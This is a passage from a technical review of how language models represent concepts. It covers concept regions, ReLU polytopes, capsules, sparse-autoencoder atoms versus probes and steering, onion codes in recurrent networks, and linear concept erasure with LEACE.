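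In the median case, 45% of tokens belonged to some group, and the algorithm treated the rest as noise. The grouped share fell from around 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. These groups showed the similarity between neighbouring layers more clearly than linear measures did, which suggests that the groups capture real detail. But a dense group doesn't have to be curved, and the method gives no coordinates along which to steer. If the days of the week form seven separate clusters, the method could list seven concepts and miss the circle. The concepts it finds also depend on the text, which for English came from Wikipedia.

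*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple region, called a capsule, to labelled examples of a concept, and this region can be followed through training. A capsule contains the activations that lie within a certain angle of a central direction and have a length between a minimum and a maximum. With 50 examples for each fit, the capsules contained an average of 94.3% of new examples of the same concept.

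That figure is weak evidence about the shape of the concepts. The 50 examples set three limits: the largest angle, the smallest length and the largest length. A new example from the same source has about a 1 in 51 chance of falling outside each limit, so about 94% should fall inside all three whatever the concept's shape. The capsules also often failed to exclude other concepts. For images, 50 to 55% of a capsule's contents belonged to the right concept in balanced tests, where 50% means no separation. For groups of related words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 79% did.

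Changes in the capsules can still show where training affects a model. When Tang and colleagues trained the image model CLIP from scratch, the capsules' central directions rotated at every depth they measured, and the capsules in the final block narrowed from roughly 67 degrees to 44. Reinforcement learning on questions about images rotated the central directions in Qwen2-VL almost only in the last layer, by about 13 degrees. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems left most concepts nearly unchanged but narrowed a few, such as the capsule for "minute" in the last layer. But a capsule's angle depends on its single most distant example, so a narrower capsule doesn't necessarily mean the whole concept has become more concentrated.

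## What is gained by treating a concept as a region?

A capsule is one simple kind of region. Researchers have proposed many others, some derived from the way a network computes and some from examples of a concept. Unlike a direction, a region includes a boundary and can consist of several separate pieces.

### How a network divides up its activation space

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b), which is zero on one side of a flat boundary and positive on the other. Each additional neuron adds a boundary. Three neurons can cut a plane into seven pieces, and N neurons can cut a space of at least N dimensions into 2^N pieces. Each piece is a polytope, a convex region with flat sides that may extend without limit.

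Within a polytope P, the same neurons stay on, also in later layers if we count their boundaries too. The network therefore computes a single linear map plus a constant,

f(x) = A_P x + c_P.

Crossing one boundary switches one neuron on or off, so neighbouring polytopes usually have similar maps. This description is exact for simple ReLU networks but only approximate for language models. Most language models use smoother activation functions and multiply activations together in their attention blocks.

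### Can one direction have several meanings?

In a network with ReLUs, scaling an activation can change which output scores highest, even though the activation's direction stays the same. If the network were linear throughout, doubling an activation would double every score, and the highest would stay the highest. Suppose instead that an activation has length x along some direction, the score for "cougar" is x, and the score for "cheetah" is 3·max(0, x − 2). The answer is "cougar" up to x = 3 and "cheetah" beyond it.

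In 2022, researchers saw this happen in the image classifier InceptionV1 when they scaled up an activation for a picture of a cougar. They argued that a direction keeps its meaning only over a limited range, and that groups of neighbouring polytopes might mark out that range. They then tested three predictions using InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small.

The first argument for regions was that small ones have a single meaning. Most clusters of activations did, such as those for particular animals, DNA sequences or emotional states. Clustering activations only by which neurons were on also worked. But most of the directions that a standard decomposition method found in GPT-2 also had a single meaning, so this test gave no reason to prefer regions.

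The second prediction was that more boundaries lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class, relative to the distance between them. This was true by a small margin that was clearer in later layers. The third prediction, that a scaled activation changes class where boundaries are dense, mostly failed. The boundaries formed a dense shell between the activation and the origin, but many class changes happened further out, where boundaries were rare. The cougar example has the same mismatch, with a boundary at 2 and a change of answer at 3.

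Critics objected that transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before each block reads it. The scaling factor depends on everything in the activation, so it could move a concept into another polytope for unrelated reasons. The critics therefore expected training to favour directions over polytopes. The researchers found this plausible, and added that if all polytope boundaries pass through the origin, rescaling never moves an activation across one, and polytopes behave much like directions.

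Another objection was that even a random, untrained ReLU network has polytopes, so we can't learn anything about concepts from their existence alone. It is also unclear how regions combine. We can add a direction for "sunny day" to an activation for a duck, but nobody knew how to do the equivalent with the polytopes of sunny photos. Clustering doesn't help, because it gives each activation only one label.

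*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers newer, exploratory evidence for a more specific kind of region. It describes activation space as a set of attracting basins, where natural activations lie and where the model's layers tend to correct disturbances. It also reports separate basins for refusal and for different languages. If this is right, steering should change the output in steps, as Gupta and colleagues observed for weekdays at layer 2. This prediction does not follow from polytopes alone.

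### Stripes on tigers and zebras

A network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras must be able to separate any two of these animals with a flat boundary in its last layer, but it doesn't have to separate striped animals from plain ones this way. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, a line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

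Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, therefore replace the direction with a region that may be scattered. They take N examples p_i with the concept and N examples n_i without it, and compute

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, p_i) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, n_i),

where the kernel κ is large when two activations are close. The concept is present where ρ is positive. In practice they use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar boundary from only some of the examples. If κ depends only on distance, rotating the activation space leaves the result unchanged, though stretching it does not.

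In tests on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without, regions detected concepts in new examples more accurately than linear probes did, especially in later layers. Those layers had fewer dimensions, and a linear probe's flat boundary is harder to fit when the dimensions don't greatly outnumber the examples. The advantage could be smaller in language models, which have thousands of dimensions.

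Crabbé and van der Schaar also measured how strongly each class is associated with each concept. The share of a class's examples that fell inside the concept's region correlated with human annotations at 0.86 to 1.00, depending on the dataset. An older score based on directions correlated at only 0.52 to 0.74, but that score measures how often a small step along the concept's direction makes the class more likely. Any accurate detector would match the annotations, even if the network never used the concept, so this comparison mainly confirms that the regions are good detectors.

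### Regions made of half-spaces

A kernel can produce a region of almost any shape, but Xiong allows only intersections of half-spaces, one for each attribute of a concept. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller, so concepts can be ordered by inclusion. If an eagle has every attribute of a bird and also hunts, the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird".

This ordering comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and attributes:

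| | Flies | Has feathers | Hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bat | Yes | No | Yes |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided no other object has all of those attributes. Sparrows and eagles form one such concept (feathered flyers), and eagles and bats form another (hunting flyers). The meet of these two concepts contains the objects with the attributes of both, here only eagles. Their join is the smallest concept that contains both, here sparrows, eagles and bats. Because any two concepts have a meet and a join, the concepts form a lattice.

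Xiong proves that directions with thresholds produce a lattice in a language model. But the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, so random directions would produce a lattice too. Support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from the experiments, which used animals, plants, foods, events and cognition from the WordNet dictionary in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels. Directions from linear discriminant analysis recovered these labels with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions.

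Predictions of which concepts include which others were less accurate, with F1 scores of 57 to 77%, compared with 33 to 51% for random directions. These predictions were based on average attribute strengths, not on a test of whether one region contained another. Some of the meets are also doubtful. The top results for "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. The evidence that attributes are half-spaces is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model uses the lattice.

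*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* starts from a concept's examples instead of its attributes, and works out which sets of examples the neurons of a sparse autoencoder can pick out. With ReLU, each neuron is active on a half-space, so one neuron can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all other data. A group of neurons that must all be active can pick out more concepts. It can do so if and only if no other data lie in, or arbitrarily close to, the concept's convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all its examples.

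On the weekday circle, no single neuron can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but three together can. One is active on every day except Tuesday, another on every day except Thursday, and the third on the five working days. Each looks uninformative by itself, but only Monday, Wednesday and Friday activate all three. But if sentences about no particular day sat at the centre of the circle, any group of neurons that were all active on the seven days would also be active on those sentences, because the centre lies inside the days' convex hull.

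Curved boundaries can require many neurons. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, m neurons can reduce the error to the order of m^(−2/(r−1)). At this rate, reducing the error tenfold takes about three times as many neurons in 2 dimensions but 100,000 times as many in 11.

In trained autoencoders, the benefit of combining neurons varied. With image embeddings, combining five neurons raised the F1 score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. For one-star restaurant and shop reviews, combining three raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59. In tests of 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on the first letters of words, regions closely matched a letter in only 5% of cases, and one region for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox". In artificial data without any hierarchy, some concepts still appeared to contain others because of where the boundaries fell, so a lattice found in a model may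 also reflect those boundaries rather than a hierarchy of meanings.

### A separate subspace for each region

The method of Shafran and colleagues, a mixture of factor analyzers, combines regions with subspaces. It describes an activation in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are a few local directions, z holds the coordinates along them and ε is noise. The regions are overlapping Gaussian clouds, and the method computes how likely each activation is to belong to each one. The researchers fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions each, to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

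In one Llama region, the centre promotes words for genres, such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One local direction promotes fantasy and adventure, and another promotes spy and detective stories. Steering can therefore either move the activation part of the way to the centre μ_k, as MAxBench does with its sampled points, or add a local displacement W_k v.

Steering towards the centres worked better than steering with autoencoder atoms or mean differences in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score in Gemma. Prompting and ReFT-r1 did better still. The benefit of the centres agrees with the MAxBench results, where the offset mattered more than the number of directions.

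Another experiment tested which parts of the mixture carry information that controls the model's answers. For a city's continent, country and language, the centres alone did about as well as the full mixture, but so did a single factor analyzer with no division into regions, so we can't use these concepts to decide which shape is right. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy in Gemma was 80% with the full mixture, 39% with the centres alone and 35% with the single analyzer. This is better evidence for combining the two shapes, although the single analyzer also had far fewer directions in total.

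A broad concept such as emotion may cover several regions, so a region is not quite the same as a concept. When the researchers looked at each region's three nearest neighbours, 61% of regions had at least one on the same theme. Fitting more regions tended to make them narrower but did not consistently improve steering, so these results give no reason to treat any particular number of regions as inherent to the model. The method reconstructed activations less accurately than sparse autoencoders in 8 of 12 comparisons. It also assigns a region to an activation unlike the training data, even if none fits it well.

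### A region is a target, not a route

Knowing a region's boundary helps to decide how far to push an activation. If the region is a half-space, d·h ≥ τ, the shortest push into it is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − d·h) d / |d|².

An activation already inside the region stays where it is, and any other activation moves only as far as the boundary. However, the formula for this move adds a probe's weights to an activation, and Yao and colleagues say that step needs an inner product to justify it. When several half-spaces define the region, moving an activation across one boundary can also push it back across another.

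A kernel region has no single vector to add. We could steer in the direction in which ρ rises fastest, but that direction changes from point to point, and with a typical kernel the slope is almost zero far from all the examples. All points in the region also count equally, so there is no defined place to stop. Steering to the centre, as Shafran and colleagues do, provides one only by treating the concept as a prototype.

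### Onion codes

Some codes defeat directions but still follow a simple rule. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. Such a network reads one token at a time and keeps everything in a single running vector. In the smallest networks, that vector was roughly

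h = s₁e(t₁) + s₂e(t₂) + …,

where e(t) is a direction for the token t, and the scale s_j indicates its position j in the sequence. The researchers compare this to an onion, because the network reads the largest layer first, removes it and then reads the next.

For a small example, let the tokens A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the scales be 1 and 0.1:

| Sequence | AA | AB | BA | BB |
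|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1.1) |

The larger coordinate gives the first token. But the four points lie on a straight line, and the second token alternates A, B, A, B along it, so a linear probe for the second token can get at most three of the four right. After we subtract the first token, the second is easy to read.

Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by changing tokens in the stored sequence. In networks with 64 dimensions, exchanging a separate subspace for each position never worked, but adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position, worked 87% of the time. Networks with 1,024 dimensions did have a separate subspace for each position, yet the scaled change still worked 94% of the time, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. In the 64-dimensional networks, a nonlinear probe designed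 to read the whole sequence at once failed. A nonlinear probe can therefore miss information that is present if its design doesn't suit the code.

The researchers did not test transformers. Rescaling the residual stream would not by itself rule out onion codes in transformers, because it preserves the ratios between the scales. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that seven language models represent concepts mainly in an activation's angle, and that its length affects how stable steering is. This is evidence that the models do not store concepts in the total length, but the four vectors in the table also differ in angle.

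We could describe an onion code with regions by giving every sequence its own region. Sequences of nine tokens from a set of 30 would require about 20 trillion regions, whereas the rule needs only 30 token vectors and a scale for each of the nine positions. The rule also predicts the vector for an unrecorded sequence, which a list of regions can't do.

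## Why do sparse autoencoders disagree with probes and with one another?

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called atoms, from a model's activations without concept labels. If the model stored its concepts as a fixed set of directions and the autoencoder recovered them, the atoms should detect concepts and steer the model about as well as vectors computed from labelled examples. Two training runs of the autoencoder should also find the same atoms. Experiments have often contradicted both expectations.

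### Weak atoms and unstable dictionaries

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE atoms with supervised methods on the same concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included harder examples that used a related word in another sense.

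The mean difference and similar supervised methods were best at detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs trailed the mean difference in both tests.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) summarises two other studies with similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no practical advantage in sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few SAE coefficients. Karvonen and others found that better scores on the usual SAE measures did not lead to better practical performance. In MAxBench, however, SAE atoms did about as well as the mean difference or slightly better.

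In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. For one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms shared only 30% of their atoms. They found the same instability in three models. SAEs with the standard ReLU encoder were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

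### Choosing atoms by their effect on the output

SAEs may steer badly because researchers pick the wrong atoms. Researchers usually label an atom by reading the texts that activate it, which shows what the atom detects but not how adding it to the model's activations changes the output.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures these separately. It starts with the tokens an atom would promote if the model converted it directly into word scores. The input score measures how well these tokens match the texts that activate the atom, and the output score measures how well they match the atom's effect on what the model writes. Atoms with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note that the two scores are rarely high for the same atom, so a search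 based on activating texts will tend to miss the best steering vectors.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the atoms whose activity best predicts a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it. Atoms similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that several atoms can share one concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench with better labels. They matched atoms in Gemma-2-9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their Stack Exchange posts. They then discarded atoms with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. With these atoms, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still not as well as prompting.

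This comparison is more favourable to SAEs than the original, because Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts before testing, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the dictionary had a promising atom. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some atoms steer well, but not that an SAE has a good atom for whatever concept a user needs. But the choice of atoms didn't change the models or their concepts, so a change in the shape of the concepts can't explain the improvement.

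A label can also be right only at some steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied an atom in Qwen3-1.7B that is active when the model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such disclaimers. Adding a large amount of the atom removed all of them. At half that strength, the model adopted a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A search of 50 atoms in Qwen found no other coherent switches of this kind. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change the model's voice generally also degraded its text.

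### What can each unit respond to?

For each concept it learns, an SAE has a vector of encoder weights that detects the concept and a decoder vector, called an atom, that rebuilds it. Jørgensen and Hansen compare these two vectors to the filter and pattern of Haufe and colleagues, and steer with the atom for that reason. *Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur and others, argues that the choice of encoder limits which concepts an SAE can find.

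The encoder first computes a score for every unit, v = Wᵀh + b. It then turns the scores into coefficients. In the ReLU and TopK designs, this second step is a projection, meaning that it replaces v with the nearest point in a set S of permitted coefficient lists:

g(v) = the π in S with the smallest |π − v|².

ReLU permits any list without negative numbers. TopK also requires at most k of the numbers to be nonzero. JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a threshold to zero, combines two projections.

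The region of activation space where a unit is active depends on the activation function. A ReLU unit is active where w·h + b > 0, which is a half-space. A JumpReLU unit's region is also a half-space, but with a shifted boundary. A TopK unit is active only when its score is among the k highest, so its region depends on all the other units. Without the constants b, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. Whether a TopK unit is active then depends only on the activation's direction, and its region consists of pyramids that widen from the origin.

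A unit can have a single meaning only if the region where it is active fits the concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle. They also assume that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, because they use the same number of active units for every activation.

Hindupur and others designed an alternative, SpaDE, to avoid these assumptions. Each unit has a prototype w_i, a point in activation space, and the coefficients depend on squared distances to the prototypes:

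z = Sparsemax(−λd), where d_i = |h − w_i|².

Sparsemax projects onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and λ controls how quickly a unit's response falls with distance. Any half-space that contains the centre of the weekday circle also contains at least one of the days, but SpaDE can give the centre its own prototype. With λ = 2 and prototypes at the centre and the seven days, each of these eight points activates only its own unit. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday activates the units for both days equally.

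The researchers tested the predictions in four settings:

- **Separability.** In two dimensions, they made clusters at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU units detected a linearly separable cluster perfectly (F1 = 1) but scored at most 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE detected both perfectly.
- **Dimension.** Five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other three types could adjust the number of active units.
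- **Artificial grammar.** In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE units detected the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU units were less accurate.
- **Images.** For ten kinds of object in the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE's best units matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs.

SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts differ in distance, and it sometimes split one cluster into several. The tests also used concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb, but a language model's activation usually contains many concepts at once. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, 19 atoms are enough to represent each day and month separately, but representing every combination with its own prototype takes 84. Bhalla and colleagues prove that prototypes fitted to such sums can't lie close to the curves of the separate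 concepts. When they trained SpaDE on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained about 62% of the variance in activations, compared with at least 84% for the standard designs.

The encoder's assumptions can explain why SAEs of different designs find different concepts, but not why the SAEs in AxBench detected concepts less well than the mean-difference probe. Those SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, so each unit is active on a half-space, the same shape the probe uses.

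### Covering a curve in patches

Bhalla and colleagues ask how an SAE represents a concept that lies on a curve. Suppose a manifold occupies a flat subspace of k dimensions. The SAE captures it if the same small group S of at most k atoms can rebuild every point x on it:

|x − Σ_{i∈S} z_i(x) d_i| ≤ ε.

Here d_i is an atom, z_i(x) its coefficient and ε the permitted error. The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling takes two forms, and each leaves its own pattern in which atoms are active together:

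| Arrangement | Atoms in use | Joint activity |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | One small group for the whole manifold | All active together |
| Tiling by shattering | Many, each on its own stretch | One atom's activity excludes the others |
| Tiling by dilution | Many, in overlapping and redundant groups | Some pairs active together, others exclusive |

The researchers prove that good reconstruction implies capture if k atoms span the subspace and all atoms in the dictionary are far enough apart. For a circle, the cosines between atoms must stay below 1/3. The theorem concerns an idealised encoder, and its proof allows negative coefficients. Real SAEs don't allow them, so they need at least three atoms to represent a circle centred on the origin. An SAE that misses the definition of capture by an atom or so has therefore not failed to represent the concept.

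The first test used artificial data with 48 known manifolds: six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. TopK SAEs with 512 atoms came closest to capture with around four active atoms (k = 4). The manifolds shattered with fewer active atoms and became diluted with more. But spanning four of these shapes would take ten or eleven active atoms on average, so even the best setting can't have fully captured most of the manifolds.

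Next, they trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, and two variants of TopK (BatchTopK and Matryoshka). The concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. For each concept, they added atoms one by one and measured how much of the manifold the atoms could rebuild. The reconstruction levelled off only after they had added many more atoms than the manifold has dimensions, which indicates dilution.

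Single atoms typically responded to a limited part of a manifold, and their ranges overlapped. In the manifold for calendar years, some atoms carried information about the decade, while others were active for years ending in a particular digit. The dictionary therefore preserves the manifold's geometry, but only across multiple atoms.

To recover it, the researchers group the atoms by their joint activity, using Ising couplings. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used, didn't separate the atoms for colours, days and temperature. Atoms on opposite sides of a circle, for example, point in opposite directions even though they belong to the same concept. Ising couplings, which also count strong mutual exclusion as a link, did separate the three concepts. So did the probability that one atom is active when another is. Using the couplings on a whole dictionary, the researchers also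 found political leaning and a manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts, which they hadn't been looking for. They describe the procedure as a workaround, because atoms that belong to several concepts blur the groups.

### Does a mismatch of shape explain the disagreements?

Bhalla and colleagues show experimentally that SAEs spread manifolds over many atoms. They suggest that manifolds also explain why dictionaries are unstable and why steering with single atoms is weak, but these explanations go beyond what the experiments show.

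SAEs may differ between training runs because many tilings of the same curve are equally good, so each run can find a different one. The closest test of this explanation compared SAEs of different types. Their atoms matched poorly overall, but on points from a known manifold, their coefficients described positions in much the same way. This supports the idea that geometry is more stable than atoms. However, the different types have different encoders, so the test doesn't show why two SAEs of the same type disagree when only the random seed changes.

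Tiling alone may not explain the differences between runs. Suppose two runs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced atoms, with the second set shifted by half a step. Each atom then has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart in the other run, or 0.99 if there are 24 atoms. Fine tilings of a simple curve should therefore look similar between runs. The weekdays leave even less room for variation because their activations form seven separate clusters. Larger differences would require coarser tilings or manifolds with more dimensions.

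Training could also explain why SAEs disagree. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so the loss can't identify the right one. If a model has more features than the SAE has atoms, each run may also learn a different subset of them. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs trained on the same activations, so the shape of the concepts can't be the only cause. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training SAEs with several seeds on artificial data made only of straight directions, then on data with known curves.

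For steering, the argument is that a single atom pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. This is plausible and may help explain why steering is unreliable in general. It doesn't explain why atoms did worse than the mean difference in AxBench, because the mean difference is also a single straight vector and would leave the manifold too. Bhalla and colleagues' steering experiments moved activations between the averages of neighbouring values, so they didn't test single atoms.

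Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for the cause in the model's later layers. They removed one atom at a time from activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the logits changed in up to 64 contexts. Removing a given atom always shifts the activation along the same line, so any difference in the direction of its effects across contexts must come from the later layers.

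Across three types of SAE, 10,632 atoms related to which country a city is in were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 of them had effects in one consistent direction. Another 14 to 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure. Consistent effects were also rare among atoms for tasks such as copying a word from the prompt (3 of 239). Removing nine of these task atoms together still lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active atoms left it at 93.6% on average.

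An atom can therefore be important without being a good steering vector, whatever the shape of its concept. But Hoang and colleagues didn't test supervised vectors the same way, and Shafran and Geva found that the best steering directions for supervised concepts also change with the context. So Hoang and colleagues' result doesn't explain the gap between atoms and the mean difference either. The choice of atoms is a better supported explanation, because choosing different atoms from the same dictionaries improved steering.

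Some concepts may need several atoms. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three nearly perpendicular atoms in Qwen. Suppressing any one of them did not damage the model's recipes or repair instructions, but suppressing all three emptied these texts of content. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random vectors changed the length and angle of the activations by the same amount. This supports studying atoms in groups, but the concept behind such a group could be a subspace or a region as easily as a curve.

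### Comparing dictionaries with labelled concepts

We can also judge a dictionary by checking whether it contains concepts that people have already labelled. Rocchi and colleagues do this with concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and base their final answer only on those predictions. Both a bottleneck model and an SAE have a list of directions, and the non-negative combinations of each list form a cone. If the SAE has found the labelled concepts, its cone should contain their directions, ideally as combinations of only a few of the SAE's directions.

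They measured this in three vision models, using photographs of birds and the general image collection ImageNet. Coverage is the share of the labelled directions' squared length that the atoms can rebuild. R² measures how well a linear formula predicts the labelled concepts from all the SAE's coefficients. F1 compares the most active atoms in an image, each translated into its closest labelled concept, with the image's most active labelled concepts. These are the scores for the model ResNet-50 with TopK SAEs:

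| Images | Dictionary | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The random dictionaries had better coverage than the trained ones, because atoms that point in all directions can reconstruct almost anything. High coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the atoms are good. The bird results also help explain why probes and atoms disagree. A linear probe on all the coefficients could predict the labelled concepts almost perfectly, but few individual atoms corresponded to those concepts. A random dictionary still reached an R² of 0.85, so most of the probe's success doesn't depend on what the SAE learned.

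The type of SAE affected coverage much more than it affected R². For the same model and bird images, coverage was 0.73 for standard ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs and 0.25 for TopK, while R² was 0.96 to 0.98 for all three. Dictionaries can thus hold nearly the same readable information in atoms that point in different directions. The comparison also has a problem, because the bottleneck model's directions are probe weights, while the atoms are displacements. Correlated noise can make these point in different directions even when both belong to the same concept, which would lower coverage.

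Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, object to comparing directions by their ordinary angles, because many differences between activations don't matter for the task at hand. They train a classifier for the task and compute

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability and g is the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the activation. The average covers inputs about which the classifier is uncertain. They then measure the similarity of a labelled direction q and an atom d by qᵀFd, divided by the lengths of q and d under F. Two directions count as similar if moving along either would change the classifier's answer in the same way. This measure still treats probe weights as displacements, so it doesn't remove the mismatch between q and d.

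Parisini and colleagues use it to look for missing concepts. In a sarcastic headline detection task, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but the intensity of the sentiment rises with both. An atom for intensity would therefore align with two opposing concepts. They call such a contradiction "frustration" and take it as a sign that the list of labelled concepts is incomplete.

In 600 artificial datasets, the task-based measure detected frustration, but ordinary angles did not do so reliably. The researchers then tested the measure on sarcasm and on telling gulls from terns. In both tasks, frustration between the first two labelled concepts fell when the researchers added the third to the bottleneck model, while the version of the measure based on ordinary angles showed no difference. The evidence from these real tasks is weak because each comparison used only ten overlapping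 splits of one dataset and had a p-value of 0.0488.

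## Why can a concept still be read after it has been removed?

Methods that delete a concept from activations usually guarantee only that linear probes can no longer detect it. A nonlinear probe may still detect it, and the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear, may still use it. Unlearning methods change the weights instead, and researchers mostly judge these methods by the model's answers. A fact can disappear from the answers while the weights still store it.

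### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* guarantees linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, no predictor of the form Ah + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This is equivalent to the equal class averages described earlier, and to every coordinate of the activation having zero covariance with every class label.

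The proof that equal averages are enough is short. With a convex loss, replacing a predictor's outputs for a class with their average can't raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, this average is the output at the class's average activation. If all classes share one average activation, the predictor ends up with the same output for all of them, so it can't beat a constant. The link to covariance is

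Cov(h, z_j) = P(z_j = 1) (E[h | z_j = 1] − E[h]),

where z_j is 1 for examples of class j and 0 for all others.

LEACE, the method, makes these covariances zero in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by a whitening matrix W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Every direction now has a variance of 1.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels, and project onto the subspace they span. With two classes, this is a single direction.
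3. Undo the whitening for the projected part and subtract the result from the original activation.

In one formula, h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ), where P is the projection in step 2.

Whitening makes a difference when the noise is correlated. In the earlier example of a tilted detector, the mean difference was (1, 0), and both coordinates had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. Ordinary projection gives every activation the same first coordinate, so the average squared change is 1.25 if the classes are equally large. LEACE replaces the first coordinate, measured from its mean, with 0.9 times the second, which is the best linear guess without knowing the class. Both methods give the classes equal averages, but the average squared change with LEACE is only 0.44.

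Small edits also make experiments easier to interpret. *LEACE* tested how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, by erasing them at every layer. It fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what later layers receive. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An earlier method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90), so it probably destroyed much else besides parts of speech. LEACE had the same problem in three of four Pythia models, where its loss was also above the frequency baseline.

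### The weekend after erasure

The seven days on the idealised circle vary equally in all directions of their plane, so whitening only rescales the plane. LEACE then deletes the weekend direction, as in the earlier example. Both classes average zero on the remaining axis, so linear probes fail, and applying LEACE again would change nothing.

A nonlinear probe can still identify the weekend by squaring the coordinate, because the result is 0.19 only for Saturday and Sunday.

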